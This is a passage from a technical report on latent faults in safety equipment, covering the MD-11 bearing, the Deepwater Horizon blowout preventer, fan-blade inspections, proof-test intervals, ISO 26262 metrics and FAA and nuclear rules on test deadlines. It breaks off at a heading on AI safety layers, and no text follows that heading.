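The FAA grounded the MD-11 after the accident. In May 2026 it allowed the aircraft to fly again with the redesigned bearing, more frequent inspections and a new bearing every 4,000 cycles. That limit is about two-thirds of the age at which mechanics found the cracked lug in 2007. FedEx resumed flights, while UPS retired its MD-11s. The NTSB expected to need more than another year for its final report, which may change the account given at the hearing.

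### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

Boeing had broken bearings to examine, but the faults on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig gave no such warning. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the rig, killing 11 workers. A blowout preventer on the seabed should have sealed the well. Its last means of doing so was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut through the drill pipe and close off the well.

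If the rig lost contact with the preventer, an automatic system was supposed to close the ram. Either of two control units, the blue and yellow pods, could do this alone, using its own batteries. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, reported in 2014 that both pods had wiring and battery faults. A wiring error had drained a battery in the blue pod and left the pod unable to work.

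The yellow pod had two faults. The valve that started the closing sequence had two electric coils, and either should have been able to open it. Someone had wired one coil backward, so when both were powered, their magnetic fields opposed each other and the valve stayed shut. But one of the pod's batteries had also run down, so only one coil had power. The CSB concluded that the second fault canceled the first and that the yellow pod probably did close the ram on the night of the explosion.

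The ram still did not seal the well. According to the CSB, pressure had buckled the drill pipe and pushed it off center, so the blades punctured the pipe instead of cutting cleanly through it.

BP, which operated the well, had reached a different conclusion in its own investigation in 2010. It also found a weak battery in the blue pod and a faulty valve in the yellow one, but thought that neither pod had completed the emergency sequence and that the ram closed only later, during attempts to operate the preventer with underwater vehicles. BP had a financial interest in finding faults on a rig that belonged to another company, Transocean. But the two investigations disagree mainly about what the faults did that night, and much less about whether they existed. If BP was right, the faults prevented the automatic closure when the crew most needed it, whereas on the CSB's account the system worked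 by luck and the faults made little difference to the outcome.

Routine tests covered the parts that the crew used in ordinary drilling, but not the automatic emergency system as a whole. A complete test before the preventer went to the seabed would have had a good chance of revealing the dead blue pod. But the yellow pod could have passed that test with one battery flat, and replacing the battery would then have disabled the valve. A test of the whole system can therefore miss a fault that a separate test of each coil's wiring would reveal.

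### Who knew, and for how long

| Fault | What people knew | Who knew | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prairie Island oil filters | Mechanics had not replaced them | Maintenance staff, but no deferral reached an engineer | Four years in use, two of them past the due date |
| V.C. Summer trip device | The overhaul did not cover it, and the turbine had tripped without explanation | The owner had the information but did not connect it | About 19 years without refurbishment |
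| MD-11 bearing and lugs | Bearings broke and sometimes damaged the lugs | Boeing; UPS and the FAA knew only part of this | 23 years from the first report to the crash |
| Deepwater Horizon pods | Apparently nothing | Nobody, as far as the investigations show | Unknown |

The times in the table measure different things. The weakness in the MD-11's design had been known for 23 years, but the bearing that broke on the accident aircraft may have been cracked for only a small part of that time. The V.C. Summer pump went 19 years without refurbishment and passed many quarterly tests in that period. The time given for the oil filters is the only one fairly close to the age of the fault itself, if an overdue filter counts as a fault.

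More testing would have helped most on the Deepwater Horizon. Boeing needed to check its assumption about the second lug against the damage mechanics were finding, and to tell the airlines about that damage. UPS could inspect its aircraft as often as it liked, but had no particular reason to look harder at a bearing whose failure seemed harmless.

None of these cases shows how often such faults occur, and after a disaster a rare kind of fault can look as important as a common one. Investigators examined the blowout preventer so thoroughly because the well had blown out, and nobody took apart a random sample of working preventers for comparison. Combined faults are also more likely than single ones to cause an accident, since a single fault in one pod would probably have left the other able to work.

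Estimating how common a fault is requires inspecting equipment that wasn't selected because it had failed. UPS did roughly this after the Louisville crash. It inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken bearing rings on three, or about 12 percent, according to Aviation Week & Space Technology. That share is high for a failure with only ten earlier recorded cases across all operators, which suggests that many broken rings had gone unnoticed or unreported. Because UPS inspected only 26 aircraft, the true rate for similar fleets could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 30 percent. Its aircraft were also old, so the rate was probably lower in earlier years, when MD-11s were younger.

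## Tests and monitoring that find latent faults

UPS found its three broken bearing rings by inspecting aircraft that seemed to work. Owners of other equipment can also test it by making it perform its function, program it to check itself, or measure signs of wear. Methods that exercise more of the protective function generally reveal more kinds of fault, but they tend to cost more and interrupt more work.

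### Full proof tests

An end-to-end proof test checks the whole safety system, from the sensor to the final action. To test a chemical tank's high-pressure shutdown system, a technician applies pressure to the sensor and confirms that the valve closes. According to Green and Bell, the written procedure should give the pressure at which the system must act, the allowed error and the expected response time. The technician should also cut the signal and the power or air supply to check that the valve moves to its safe position.

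Redundant parts need separate tests. If either of two relays can cut the power, a test that triggers both at once will pass even if one of them is stuck.

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives several reasons why periodic tests leave dangerous faults in place. Testing would destroy some parts, such as the canisters of powder that suppress explosions. Technicians can't test others in the usual way while the plant is running, or without exposing themselves to high pressure or toxic material. Some kinds of failure have no direct test. Some test methods are inadequate, for instance because they don't check each redundant channel.

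Estimates of coverage differ even for similar tests. Valve Magazine (2017) puts the coverage of closing a valve completely at about 70 percent, and possibly much lower if the valve has to shut tightly. The earlier valve example assumed 85 percent. In *Frequently Asked Question*, a reply to a customer, the safety consultancy exida accepts 95 percent as realistic if the test goes beyond a full stroke, for example with a leak test at operating conditions. These estimates are all for typical valves, so an owner who uses one should check which test it describes.

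A test should also start with the equipment in the condition it was in during ordinary operation. If a technician frees a sticky valve before the official test, the valve will pass and the record will show no fault. Green and Bell therefore recommend recording the results both as found and as left.

A faulty test instrument can affect many devices at once. If a pressure gauge turns out to be wrong, Green and Bell recommend rechecking the equipment that technicians tested with it. The recheck may have to go back as far as the gauge's last successful calibration.

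### Partial tests

A full test of a shutdown valve stops the flow, so a plant that runs continuously may have few chances to do one. A partial-stroke test moves the valve a short way, often 10 to 20 percent of its travel, and back while the plant keeps running. This shows that the valve is not stuck open and that the actuator, the device that drives it, can start it moving, but not that the valve would close fully or seal.

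HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* shows how to allow for this when calculating PFD. Engineers divide a valve's dangerous failures into those that the partial test reveals and those that need a full test. Suppose a monthly partial test reveals 60 percent of the faults and a yearly full test reveals all of them. The average PFD would then be 55 percent lower than with the yearly test alone. But if the owner took the partial tests as a reason to do the full test only every three years, the average PFD would be 25 percent higher than with yearly full tests alone, because the 40 percent of faults that the partial test misses would last three times as long.

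### Automatic self-diagnosis

Electronic equipment can check itself far more often than a technician could. A controller can test its own memory and confirm that a sensor's signal is within the possible range. It can also check that an output circuit is intact by sending a pulse too short to move the valve. A fault found this way lasts perhaps eight hours before somebody repairs it, whereas under yearly proof tests it would last six months on average.

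Self-diagnosis is worse at finding faults outside the electronics. If the pipe between a tank and its pressure sensor is blocked, the sensor may keep sending a steady, plausible reading. Comparing that reading with another sensor's would probably reveal the problem, unless both sensors use the same pipe.

Diagnostic functions can also fail unnoticed, or their alarms may not reach anyone. Operations Engineer's *testing of safety systems* therefore includes scheduled tests of these functions in a full test program, to check that they produce the right response.

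Real demands can serve as tests too. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010) treats them separately from self-tests and planned functional tests. If a plant shuts down for a reason other than a test, the crew can check whether each valve closed and how long it took. Somebody has to check the individual parts, because a system with a working spare can shut down normally despite a fault.

### Condition monitoring and visual inspection

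Condition monitoring measures signs of deterioration, such as vibration or heat, without making the equipment perform its protective function. It can reveal damage before a part fails, but only if the damage changes what the instruments measure. The surveys at North Hyde, for example, could not detect moisture in a bushing.

Proof tests can provide similar warnings if someone compares the results over time. Green and Bell recommend looking for drift and slower responses even when the equipment passes. A valve that took four seconds to close three years ago and now takes nine may still meet a ten-second limit, but it probably won't for much longer.

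Visual inspection does not operate any part of the protective function. An inspector can see corrosion, a damaged cable or water getting into a housing, but not whether a relay's contacts have welded together inside a sealed case. Inspection can also find faults that people cause. When reviewing failed tests, Green and Bell ask whether someone disconnected a wire, set the device up incorrectly or isolated it from the process. A pressure sensor can pass a bench test and still be useless on the plant because someone left the valve between it and the process closed.

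### Cracks that inspectors took for paint

On February 13, 2018, a fan blade broke in the right engine of a United Airlines Boeing 777 near Hawaii. The crew landed the plane and nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021) traced the break to a fatigue crack that had started inside the hollow titanium blade, where visual inspection could not find it.

Pratt & Whitney, the engine's manufacturer, used thermal acoustic imaging to look for such cracks. Sound energy shakes the blade, the two sides of any crack rub together, and a thermal sensor picks up the heat. The March 2010 image of the blade showed a small indication where the blade later broke, and the July 2015 image showed a larger one in the same area. Both times, inspectors attributed the indication to the paint that the process requires and let the blade return to service.

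The method had revealed the crack, so the weakness was in how people interpreted the images. The two inspectors who did this work had each received about 40 hours of on-the-job training. Certification in two more established methods, eddy current and ultrasonic inspection, requires 40 hours in a classroom and at least 1,200 hours of practical experience. Pratt & Whitney did not have to set up formal training because it still classed the method as "new and emerging", even though it had introduced it ten years earlier and had since inspected thousands of blades with it. The company once offered a course, but kept both inspectors out of it so they could clear a backlog.

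The inspectors also had little chance to learn from experience, because the engineers never told them whether the blades they rejected were cracked. False indications were a problem because afternoon sun through the windows and workers who came into the air-conditioned room to cool off produced ghost images. An inspector who often sees false indications and never hears about the real ones may reasonably come to assume that an indication is caused by paint rather than a crack.

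Claims Journal's *How Cracks in Jet Engines Elude Exams, With Deadly Results* reports that the inspector from 2015 told investigators he sometimes felt pressure to get blades out faster, though nobody had forced him to accept a flawed one.

The earlier calculation of how rarely two inspections both miss a defect assumes the misses are independent. Here the inspectors made the same mistake twice, and a third inspection under the same conditions might well have missed the defect too. But the indications must have been easier to recognize once investigators knew where the blade had broken.

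The best available measure of how often inspectors made such mistakes comes from Pratt & Whitney's later review of the records for all 9,606 blades of this type that it had inspected. Aviation Week's *Fan Blade Fatigue Evidence In United 777 Engine Failure* reports that about 300 of them, or 3 percent, were removed from service. That percentage is only a rough guide to the error rate, because some of the removed blades may have been sound and the review could not find cracks that had left no sign in the images.

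The review also missed at least one blade that later failed. On February 20, 2021, a blade broke on another United 777, near Denver. Its 2016 inspection had produced two faint indications, which the inspector attributed to camera noise or loose grit, according to Associated Press' *A United Airlines jet engine that rained parts on Denver suburbs* (2023). Aviation Week reports that the 2016 data was reviewed again in 2018, but the blade stayed in service. It broke 2,979 cycles after the 2016 inspection, less than half of the 6,500 allowed between inspections.

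The NTSB concluded that the inspections were too far apart. It also thought that Pratt & Whitney should have stripped, repainted and inspected the blade again, or passed the unclear indications to a team for review. A new image could have settled whether the indications came from grit, but re-examining the old one could not.

### How often to test

An owner can also rearrange the formula for average PFD to find how often they need to test. In reliability-centered maintenance, the result is the failure-finding interval.

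Let M_d be the device's mean time between failures, M_h the mean time between demands and M_a the shortest tolerable mean time between accidents. The failure rate is 1/M_d, so with a test every τ years the average PFD is about τ/(2M_d). Demands come at a rate of 1/M_h. The accident rate is the PFD multiplied by the demand rate, and it should be no higher than 1/M_a:

τ/(2M_d M_h) = 1/M_a

Solving for τ gives the longest acceptable interval:

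τ = 2M_d M_h/M_a

The RCM Handbook, an online guide to the method, gives the equivalent form 2UM_d, where U is the acceptable share of time without protection and equals M_h/M_a in the formula above.

The invented relay has a mean time between failures of 114 years, and the machine it protects overheats once in ten years. If the owner can tolerate an accident once in 1,000 years, the relay can be out of action at most 1 percent of the time, and the longest test interval is 2 × 114 × 10/1,000, or about 2.3 years.

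The test interval depends on whether the tolerable accident rate is for one machine or the whole company. If a company has 100 of these machines and wants no more than one accident in 1,000 years among all of them, each machine can have no more than one every 100,000 years. The test interval then shrinks to about eight days. The company would probably do better to fit a second relay, or one that can check itself.

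The result is a rough estimate. According to The 61508 Association's *Effects of Proof Testing* (2024), the reliability of similar components can easily vary by a factor of three in either direction, depending on where they are installed. The right interval for the relay could therefore be anywhere from nine months to almost seven years.

The formula also assumes that the test can reveal every fault. If it could reveal only 90 percent of them, then over 20 years of service the remaining faults would use up most of the 1 percent allowance, so the owner would have to test about every four months.

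### When more testing does harm

A device may be unable to do its job while somebody is testing it. Suppose the relay's test takes two hours and the machine keeps running without protection. With τ now in hours, the test adds 2/τ to the average PFD:

PFDavg ≈ λτ/2 + 2/τ

The total PFD is lowest with a test every 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, when each part contributes 0.001. With weekly tests, it would be 0.012, more than twice the 0.0046 for yearly tests. If the owner can stop the machine for the test, the part of the risk that comes from testing disappears.

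A technician may also leave the device unable to work. For example, someone testing a pressure sensor may close the valve that connects it to the tank, then forget to reopen it. If this happens after a proportion p of tests and the next test corrects it, the device will be out of action for a proportion p of the time. Testing more often doesn't reduce that proportion, because it corrects each mistake sooner but also creates more chances to make one.

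The engineering-software company Bentley includes p among the terms for its failure-finding formulas. Subtracting it from the acceptable share of time without protection gives

τ = 2M_d(U − p)

If technicians left the relay disconnected after one test in 200, p would be 0.005, half of the relay's 1 percent allowance, and the longest acceptable interval between tests would fall from 2.3 years to 1.1. At one test in 100, no interval would be short enough. Having a second person check each relay after the test, or briefly checking that it responds, would help much more than changing the test schedule.

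Testing also wears equipment out, which Martorell and colleagues allowed for in their model. An emergency diesel generator tested every week starts about 500 times in ten years, and most of those starts would not have happened without the tests. A plant may be able to limit the wear by testing the electronics often and starting the engine less often, but the electronic tests will not reveal an engine that cannot start.

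### Staggered tests

A technician who tests each of two redundant relays once a year can test both on the same day or test them six months apart. With staggered tests, one of the relays is tested every six months, so the longest time both can be stuck before a test reveals a fault falls from a year to six months.

To calculate the benefit, let t be the time since the latest test. The relay with the more recent test has a chance λt of being stuck, and the other has a chance λ(t + τ/2). The pattern repeats every half-interval, so the average PFD of the pair is

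PFDavg = (2/τ) ∫₀^(τ/2) λt × λ(t + τ/2) dt = (5/24)(λτ)²

Testing both relays on the same day gives an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of (λτ)²/3, where λ is each relay's failure rate and τ is the time between its tests. Staggering the tests lowers this average by 37.5 percent. For the hypothetical relays, with yearly tests and independent failures, it falls from 0.000026 to 0.000016. Staggering also halves the highest PFD during the test cycle.

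The benefit is greater when common-cause failures dominate. If damp has corroded both relays, a test of either one can reveal it, and staggering provides such a test every six months. With 5 percent common-cause failures, the pair's PFD falls from 0.00024 to 0.00012. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2024) points out that this reduction depends on the technician testing the second relay as soon as the first one fails. If the technician only repairs the first, the second stays stuck until its own test.

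Contini, Copelli and colleagues (2013), in *IEC 61508*, used fault-tree software to see when staggering tests is worthwhile. For two devices with perfect tests and no common causes of failure, staggering lowered the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) by about 37 percent, and for three by 68 percent. But when tests detected only 90 percent of faults, staggering two devices reduced the PFD by only 16 percent, and at 70 percent detection by 5 percent, because most of the risk then came from faults that no test would reveal.

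Staggering the tests also makes a technician less likely to make the same mistake on both relays. But The 61508 Association notes that operators very rarely rotate tests among the sensors of one safety function. Rotating tests requires more visits, and perhaps more shutdowns, which can be hard to arrange.

### The latent-fault metric for road vehicles

Car owners don't proof-test their electronic steering or brakes, so manufacturers rely largely on self-diagnosis. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, sets targets for what share of faults self-diagnosis should find. The targets depend on the function's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D.

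Engineers add up the rates of random failures in the safety-related hardware and sort them by their effects. Some failures have no effect on safety. Some can cause the hazard on their own, because no safety mechanism prevents it. Others are dangerous only in combination with another independent failure. A failure in this last group counts as latent if no safety mechanism detects it within a set time and the driver doesn't notice it. The latent-fault metric is

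LFM = 1 − λ_latent/(λ_total − λ_single)

where λ_single is the rate of failures that can cause the hazard on their own. The standard has a separate score for these, the single-point fault metric, which is 1 − λ_single/λ_total. *Fault Metrics Intro*, an online introduction to the standard, notes that the single-point metric treats faults that need a partner as if they were safe, which is probably why the standard has a latent-fault metric as well.

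Suppose a steering controller has 1,000 failures per billion hours. Ten can cause a hazard on their own, and 99 of the other 990 are latent. Its single-point score is 99 percent and its latent-fault score is 90 percent, which are exactly the targets for ASIL D.

| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Hazards from random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | No target | No target | No target |
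| ASIL B | At least 90 percent | At least 60 percent | Under 100 per billion hours |
| ASIL C | At least 97 percent | At least 80 percent | Under 100 per billion hours |
| ASIL D | At least 99 percent | At least 90 percent | Under 10 per billion hours |

The controller still misses the ASIL D target in the last column, because its ten single-point failures per billion hours already reach the limit. The two metrics are percentages, so they don't show how often the hardware fails. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, published in *In Compliance*, explains that manufacturers must therefore also estimate the hazard rate for functions at ASIL C and D.

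A controller with ten times as many failures of every kind would have the same two scores. But a latent fault would be ten times as likely to be present, and the failure that makes it dangerous would be ten times as frequent, so the two would coincide about 100 times as often over the same period of use.

A manufacturer could even raise the latent-fault score without removing any latent faults. If it added safety-related parts to the original controller that brought 990 more failures per billion hours, all harmless, the score would rise from 90 to 95 percent, but the controller would still have 99 latent failures per billion hours.

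All these figures also leave out systematic failures, which Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes as impossible to predict mathematically. A software error in the steering controller could affect every car of that model without changing any of its scores.

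## Rules that limit how long a fault may stay hidden

The latent-fault metric applies to a car's design and does not require anyone to check the finished car by a set date. For new types of airliner, US regulators also limit how long a fault may stay hidden. If an aircraft cannot reveal a dangerous latent fault by itself, its manufacturer may have to set an inspection interval that airlines must follow.

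When the FAA proposed the rule in 2022, it cited the 1991 crash of a Lauda Air Boeing 767, which killed 223 people. The aircraft had taken off with undetected contamination in a valve that controlled a thrust reverser, which turns an engine's thrust forward to slow the aircraft after landing. The contamination and a later short circuit together caused the reverser to deploy in flight. The agency later ordered a third lock for the reverser system, so that such an accident would take three failures instead of two.

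### The US rule of 2024

The FAA's final rule took effect in September 2024. It applies to new designs of large aircraft, and to older designs only when someone changes them significantly. Its central part is section 25.1309(b) of the airworthiness standards, which covers most of an aircraft's systems.

The manufacturer must first identify the significant latent failures, those that could combine with other failures or events to produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Paragraph (b)(4) requires it to eliminate each one as far as practical, for instance by adding a monitor that alerts the crew. Where that isn't practical, the manufacturer must minimize the time the failure can stay hidden. In its guidance, the FAA prefers checks built into the design to maintenance at long intervals. These checks include a self-test at each power-up and a pilot's check before the first flight of the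 day.

A manufacturer can skip both steps if the system would still meet the normal safety targets with the latent failure already present. A function with four independent backups, for example, may be safe enough even if one of them has silently failed.

Paragraph (b)(5) adds stricter conditions where two failures together could cause a catastrophe and either could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that it is impractical to make the system tolerate another fault. It must also limit both the probability that the latent failure is present and the probability that a second failure then causes the catastrophe.

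Section 25.1309 contains only one of the numbers that engineers use for these judgments. The others are in guidance, and a manufacturer may use another method if the FAA accepts it.

| Subject | Wording of the rule | Number in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophic condition | Extremely improbable, and never the result of a single failure | About 1 in a billion per flight hour, or less |
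| A significant latent failure that is impractical to eliminate | Minimize its latency | Probability of at most 1 in 1,000, or latent for no more than one flight |
| Two-failure catastrophe: the latent failure | Probability of at most 1 in 1,000 | The number is in the rule |
| Two-failure catastrophe: the failure that completes it | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, or less |

The ban on catastrophes caused by a single failure was accidentally dropped from the general rule in 1970, but manufacturers continued to follow the ban.

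### From a probability to an inspection interval

By the λt approximation, a limit of 1 in 1,000 at a failure rate of one in a million per hour allows an exposure time of

T = 0.001/0.000001 = 1,000 hours

An aircraft that flies ten hours a day reaches this in 100 days. A part that fails ten times as often would need a check every ten days, and one that fails a tenth as often could go almost three years between checks. The invented relay, tested yearly, has an almost 9 in 1,000 chance of being stuck just before each test, so it would fall far short of this standard.

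When several latent failures could each combine with the same second failure, their probabilities must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000. With four such failures, each occurring at a rate of one in a million per hour, mechanics would have to check all four every 250 hours.

The rule limits both failures in the pair because a bad design can still meet the overall target on average. Suppose a backup has failed unnoticed on one aircraft in ten, and the main part fails once in 100 million flight hours. Multiplying the two gives one catastrophe in a billion hours, which meets the target, but a tenth of the fleet is one failure away from catastrophe. If the backup has failed on only one aircraft in a million but the main part fails once in 1,000 hours, the product is the same, yet anyone aboard an aircraft with a failed backup faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash every hour. The limit on the latent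 failure rules out the first design, and the limit on the remaining failure rules out the second.

A design can't be at both limits at once, because the product would be ten times too high. If the latent failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the other failure can happen at most about once in a million hours. If the other failure happens once in 100,000 hours, the latent failure's probability can be at most 1 in 10,000, which shortens the inspection interval in the example from 1,000 hours to 100.

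### Maintenance tasks that airlines must do

A safety analysis that assumes a check every 1,000 hours is wrong if airlines check less often. Section 25.1309(e) therefore requires manufacturers to set certification maintenance requirements where necessary. These are scheduled tasks for detecting latent failures or wear. The manufacturer must list them among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations, which operators have to follow.

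The FAA's *Certification Maintenance Requirements*, draft guidance that would replace a 2011 edition, describes how to choose the tasks. Manufacturers list candidate tasks from the safety analysis. A task should become mandatory if it guards against a catastrophe that takes only two failures, one of them latent. The same applies to a task that is the only check on several latent failures in a larger combination, since missing it could leave all of them in place. Other candidates can sometimes stay in the ordinary maintenance program.

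If something unexpected prevents the work, an airline can ask for an "exceptional short-term extension" for one aircraft. The manufacturer should state in advance how long an extension may be, or that the task allows none. The airline should get the local FAA inspector's agreement before using an extension. Any extension the manufacturer has not listed also needs approval from the FAA branch that certifies aircraft.

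Extending a 1,000-hour interval by 10 percent raises the probability of the latent failure from 0.0010 to 0.0011 on one aircraft, which hardly matters. But an airline that took the extension every time would in effect be using a 1,100-hour interval, which nobody had approved. The draft therefore warns against repeated use. For other scheduled maintenance, the FAA caps short-term extensions at 10 percent or 500 flight hours, whichever is less. Airlines must justify them by technical analysis and may not use them to suit flight schedules or marketing.

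A run of clean inspections may not be enough to permanently lengthen a mandatory interval. In the example, where checks are 1,000 hours apart, only about one check in 1,000 finds a fault. Even if the true failure rate were ten times what the manufacturer assumed, an airline would have a 37 percent chance of finding nothing in 100 checks. The FAA draft generally calls for data from the world fleet showing that the assumed failure rates were too high, followed by a new calculation.

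### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On January 31, 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. A jackscrew, a long threaded rod turning in a nut, set the angle of the plane's horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Mechanics had not lubricated the assembly enough, and the nut's threads wore away. When the assembly failed in flight, the pilots lost control of the aircraft's pitch.

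The NTSB recommended that the FAA revise its certification rules so that manufacturers fully address wear and, as far as possible, keep it from causing a catastrophe. The FAA says it responded with the mandatory maintenance tasks in the 2024 rule and new guidance on assessing wear.

The NTSB had also found that Alaska Airlines, with the FAA's approval, had lengthened its intervals for greasing the jackscrew and checking its wear. An airline could not lengthen the interval for a mandatory wear check through its ordinary maintenance program, because the FAA treats any change to such a task as a change to the aircraft's approved design. This restriction might not cover greasing, since the draft guidance leaves normal greasing to the ordinary program, with exceptions where a safety requirement depends on lubrication. A wear check at the right interval could still reveal the effects of poor greasing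 before the threads failed.

### The manufacturers' objections

The FAA first proposed putting the 1-in-1,000 test for every significant latent failure into paragraph (b)(4) itself. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the test would apply no matter how many other failures a catastrophe required. A hidden fault that could contribute to a catastrophe only in combination with four other failures would need the same proof as one that required a single other failure. Garmin expected that manufacturers would have to redesign conventional systems or spend time negotiating exceptions.

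The FAA moved the test to guidance and acknowledged that its advisory group had recommended the number only for catastrophes caused by two failures. Garmin also obtained the exemption for systems that stay safe when the latent failure is present.

Garmin also raised a broader objection, asking whether the FAA had justified the cost of applying the new limits to systems that had never had them. The FAA replied that the right comparison was with Europe, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had adopted similar requirements on January 10, 2020. Because manufacturers already had to meet those requirements, the FAA said, a matching US rule would add little or no cost and would save companies from certifying one aircraft to two standards. Almost all the organizations that commented had asked for a closer match with Europe.

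This is a good answer for a company that sells in both markets. It doesn't show that the limits are worth their cost, because the European rule had already imposed most of it. For the same reason, less of the safety benefit can be credited to the US rule. If manufacturers already eliminated latent failures where practical, as the FAA found, the rule will change few new designs. It may matter most for a future manufacturer that would otherwise have done less.

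The two agencies worked from the same recommendations, which the advisory group delivered in May 2010. Europe took almost ten years to adopt them and the United States more than fourteen. The rules still differ in places; for example, the European rule lacks the exemption that Garmin requested. The agencies also tried to align their guidance on mandatory tasks. EASA's *Instructions for continued airworthiness* (2016) proposed changes to reduce the risks of having different documents and follow-up procedures for the same kind of task.

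### Test intervals in nuclear plants

US reactor licenses include technical specifications, which set how often the owner must test safety equipment. The standard version allows 25 percent extra time, so a test due every 92 days can wait until day 115. If the owner discovers that it has missed a test, it has 24 hours or one more test interval to do it, whichever is longer, but it must assess the risk if it takes more than 24 hours. If it misses that deadline too, operators must treat the equipment as inoperable. They then have a set time to restore it before they must shut down the reactor or take some other specified action.

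Owners in a special program can also lengthen the intervals permanently. NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), a procedure for inspectors, summarizes the conditions. For equipment in the plant's risk model, the owner must show by calculation that the change adds less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage. The limit on the added frequency of a large early release of radioactivity is a tenth of that. The combined increase from all such changes must stay within ten times these limits. A panel that includes the plant's maintenance experts and a test coordinator must approve each change, and the owner monitors the equipment afterwards.

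An owner that has already lengthened a test interval can lengthen it again only after three successful tests in a row if the interval is six months or less, or two if it is longer. This is weak evidence, because equipment that fails one test in ten still has a 73 percent chance of passing three in a row. Most of the assurance has to come from the risk calculation, which depends on the assumed failure rates. The procedure does not require inspectors to review that calculation in depth.

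The NRC's maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, requires owners to monitor important equipment against goals or show that preventive maintenance keeps it working well, and to review the results at least every two years. They must also assess the risk before taking equipment out of service for maintenance. The rule sets no test dates, and an owner can comply for years while a part ages, provided its performance stays acceptable. This is a weakness for standby equipment, because a part's performance may look acceptable until it fails a test or fails when needed.

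### Repair deadlines for known faults on airliners

An airline's minimum equipment list covers known faults. It states which items may be broken at takeoff, under what conditions and for how long. The standard repair deadlines are three days for category B, ten for category C and 120 for category D, not counting the day of discovery. Each category A item has its own deadline.

European rules let an airline extend a B, C or D deadline once, by no more than its original length, and only if events beyond the airline's control prevented the repair. In the United States, an authorized airline can extend B and C deadlines but must notify the FAA. Once the deadline passes, the aircraft stays on the ground until mechanics fix the fault.

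The main advantage of this system is that people set the deadline before the fault occurs, when no passengers are waiting to board. A mechanic who finds a broken pump can look up how long the repair may wait. If the mechanic had to decide on the spot, there would be pressure to find a reason to let the aircraft fly.

### Overdue tests and bypasses in process plants

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in chemical plants and similar industries, lets the owner set the interval between tests. The owner calculates it from the probability of failure on demand (PFD) required of the safety function. The standard requires a procedure for reviewing deferred tests and preventing long delays, but it sets no maximum delay.

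An owner could easily justify putting off the invented relay's yearly test for another year. If the machine needs safety integrity level 2, a two-year interval still meets it by calculation. But the calculation doesn't test whether the assumed failure rate is too low, and the manager who approves the deferral may be the one who would have to explain the day of production lost to the test.

The standard is stricter about bypasses, which disable a safety function so that a plant can keep running during a test or repair. The owner may run the process with a bypass in place only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures reduce the risk enough. For example, an operator might watch the temperature and be ready to stop the machine by hand. The owner must also decide in advance how long the bypass may last.

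### Who can move the date

| Limit | Who may extend it | By how much | On what evidence | What must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification maintenance requirement | The airline, if the local FAA inspector agrees | An amount set in advance, on one aircraft | An unexpected situation | The aircraft |
| Nuclear safety test | The plant owner | 25 percent, or up to one more interval after a missed test | None for the 25 percent; a risk assessment for a missed test delayed beyond 24 hours | Reliance on the equipment, which may force a shutdown |
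| Minimum equipment list, European rules | The airline | Once, by up to the original length | Events beyond its control | The aircraft |
| Process-industry test | The plant owner | No fixed maximum | The owner's own review | Whatever the owner's procedures require |

The airline rules mostly require a reason for the delay, which discourages abuse but doesn't show what condition the part is in. That is reasonable for a short extension. Delaying the work by 10 percent of the usual interval can add only about 10 percent to the chance of a latent random failure, so the inspector doesn't need to know much about the part. A process plant that wants to skip a whole year's test needs evidence about the part, and records of how similar parts have performed are much better evidence than a calculation based on the original failure rate.

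The maintenance rule doesn't fit in the table because it sets no deadline that could be extended. It may catch equipment that performs badly even when its maintenance is done on time, which a deadline would miss, but it gives little protection against a fault that no one has looked for.

### When a hard limit backfires

It is difficult to measure whether hard limits prevent accidents, because airlines, reactors and chemical plants differ in many ways besides their rules, and accidents from latent faults are rare. But a hard limit does make it harder for reasonable short delays to add up to years, as they did at North Hyde. It also means that if nobody makes a decision, the equipment stops instead of carrying on.

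But a deadline can make maintenance mistakes more likely. The FAA warns that meeting the 1-in-1,000 test could require complicated work on the flight line, where aircraft stand between flights, and that this raises the risk of mistakes. Suppose a device has a failure rate of one in a million per hour and mechanics check it on the flight line every 1,000 hours. Undetected failures disable it for 0.05 percent of the time on average. If one check in 500 leaves it disconnected until the next check, that adds 0.2 percentage points, for a total of 0.25 percent. If mechanics instead check it in a hangar every 3,000 hours, which exceeds the limit, but make this mistake only once in 5,000 checks, the total falls to 0.17 percent.

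The guidance allows such cases under paragraph (b)(4) if the manufacturer shows that meeting the number is impractical and keeps the exposure time as short as it can. For a two-failure catastrophe, the rule itself sets the number, so the manufacturer would normally have to improve the design or find an easier check. This strictness seems right, because once one fault is hidden, a single further failure would cause a crash.

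Deadlines can also lead people to record maintenance without doing it, as with the oil filters at Prairie Island. The NRC tells its inspectors to look for "unacceptable preconditioning", in which someone adjusts equipment before or during a test in a way that makes it pass. More pressure to meet deadlines could make both problems worse unless someone also checks the quality of the work.

A hard time limit works best when equipment can safely be taken out of service. Grounding an aircraft endangers nobody, but switching off a transformer may cut power to a hospital. If owners can't obey a limit without causing harm, the regulator will have to grant exceptions routinely. In such cases, requiring temporary protection, as IEC 61511 does during a bypass, is more useful than ordering a shutdown, though the owner also needs enough spare equipment to carry out the maintenance.

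A deadline for a maintenance task helps only if the task can reveal the fault. The FAA draft calls for manufacturers to verify, by test and analysis as necessary, that each mandatory task detects the intended failure and leads to its repair.

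## How fixed safety layers around AI systems become faulty without notice

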